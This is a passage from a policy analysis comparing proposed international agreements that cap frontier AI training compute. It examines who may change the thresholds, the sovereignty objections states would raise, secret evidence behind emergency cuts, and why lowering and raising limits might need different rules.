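Scholefield and colleagues describe two other designs that start with a framework convention, a broad treaty whose parties work out specific duties later in protocols. Villalobos and Maas would list the planned protocols in the treaty, with a timetable for negotiating each. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest nine protocols and define risk in words, as "tolerable" or "unacceptable", instead of setting a compute figure. Scholefield and colleagues report no voting rule for revising a limit in either design. A protocol is a treaty, so updating a threshold in one without an amendment would still require a lighter procedure, such as the adjustments under the Montreal Protocol.

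*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) imagines chips with built-in hardware that enforces agreed rules. States would still allow clusters of unprotected chips up to a certain size, and an international body would tighten or relax that limit as it learned more. Members would have to reach "some form of consensus", because no technical mechanism could stop a country with its own chip factories from making unprotected chips. The authors therefore expect continuous renegotiation, through institutions whose formality could vary.

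The most recent proposal deals with the opposite problem of how to raise a limit once AI is safer. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a five-year limit on training compute. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. These conditions would need the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

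Finke assumes that AI will keep improving under the limit through better data and algorithms, but offers no procedure for lowering the limit during the five years.

| Proposal | Who changes the threshold | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 draft | Technical body, subject to veto | Deadline for a veto, repeated emergency changes |
| Global compute cap | A future agency | Who decides before the agency exists, and by what vote |
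| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | National AI safety institutes | How they agree, and whether states can object |
| Hardware guarantees | States, by some form of consensus | Nearly the whole procedure |
| Five-year compute limit | Parties, on an organisation's proposal | How to lower the limit |

### Would states hand over the power?

Finke doubts that states would let a council of experts decide when to relax a limit. The experts might care more about rogue AI and a government more about unemployment, or the experts might be more cautious than every government that appointed them. States would see this as a loss of sovereignty and be less likely to join. Finke therefore lets the new organisation propose conditions but leaves acceptance to the parties. If unanimity proved too hard to reach, the agreement of a chosen group of states could be enough.

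The veto in the November 2025 draft meets the same objection only for Council members. Every other party must accept thresholds, and even amendments, that two governments agree on. The Council may invite selected states to join its debates, but they cannot vote. Importing countries make the same complaint about the supplier regimes. Non-members would have a stronger case, because the AI limits would apply inside their own borders. Adding states to the Council would help, but each would bring another veto. Scher and colleagues leave membership to the negotiators and concede that other major powers will join only if it serves their interests.

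A threshold change could also lead to the use of force. The draft presumes that any unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. It lets states respond to such an effort with sabotage or military force as a last resort, though they would normally have to try other measures first. If the Director-General lowered the limit, a run that was legal the day before could fall under that presumption. The draft provides no grace period for runs already under way, although the technical body could order a pause.

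A state that disliked a new limit could not easily leave either, because it would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable all its monitored chip clusters. Most arms-control treaties let a departing state keep what it has. A government that expects to lose arguments about the threshold would have good reason not to join.

MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement accepts that the political will is missing but argues that this is often true of policies until something, such as a crisis or a near miss, suddenly changes it. It proposes starting with smaller steps, such as secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. This is a fair answer to the objection that no government would sign today, but it does not show that governments frightened enough to sign would also let an official change their limits without asking them.

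### Evidence that must stay secret

The technical body may be unable to publish its best reason for lowering a threshold. If it found an algorithm that cut the cost of training dangerous AI to a tenth, a full explanation would teach others how to use it. Governments had the same worry when they added the Novichok nerve agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. But states asked to accept a tighter limit would want to see the evidence, and some would suspect that a rival had invented the danger to hold back their companies.

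Under the November 2025 draft, the technical body may give parties a summary of its tests, and the Director-General can release details if that may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. The technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives or generates. Each can then check the case for a change with its own analysts, but other parties mostly have to trust these two countries.

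Full sharing may also reduce the evidence the technical body receives. Scher and colleagues expect much of that evidence to come from national intelligence services, and they want the body to protect those services' sources and methods. But an American agency that learned of a secret Chinese advance could not tell the technical body without also informing China. The agency might withhold the information, and the Director-General would then have no grounds for an emergency change.

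### Different rules for raising and lowering

If a threshold is too low, it delays useful technology but governments can raise it later, whereas a threshold that is too high might allow an irreversible disaster. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. On that view, lowering a threshold should be easier than raising it.

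Neither MIRI draft makes that distinction. Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax the thresholds. It does, but it also makes an outdated threshold harder to lower. They also worry that overzealous officials might impose misguided restrictions with little benefit, and they see careful review as the remedy.

Conditions for raising a limit are also hard to set. Finke found no conditions for ending a treaty altogether in any of the arms-control and environmental agreements surveyed, so negotiators would have little to copy. AI companies would work hard to meet the letter of any condition, whether or not the danger had passed. If the condition were a period without serious AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident. Scher and colleagues suggest tests such as a multi-year record of solving problems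 in keeping AI aligned with human interests. But these tests are in their commentary, and the Council would be free to ignore them.

If one official could lower a threshold but raising it again required unanimity, the states whose consent the rule needs would be alarmed, and they might insist on a very high starting threshold to protect themselves. A cap on each emergency cut, such as a factor of ten in any year, would make the risk easier to accept. But the cap would prevent a large enough cut in the case that worries MIRI most, a sudden discovery that reduces the compute needed for training by a factor of a hundred.
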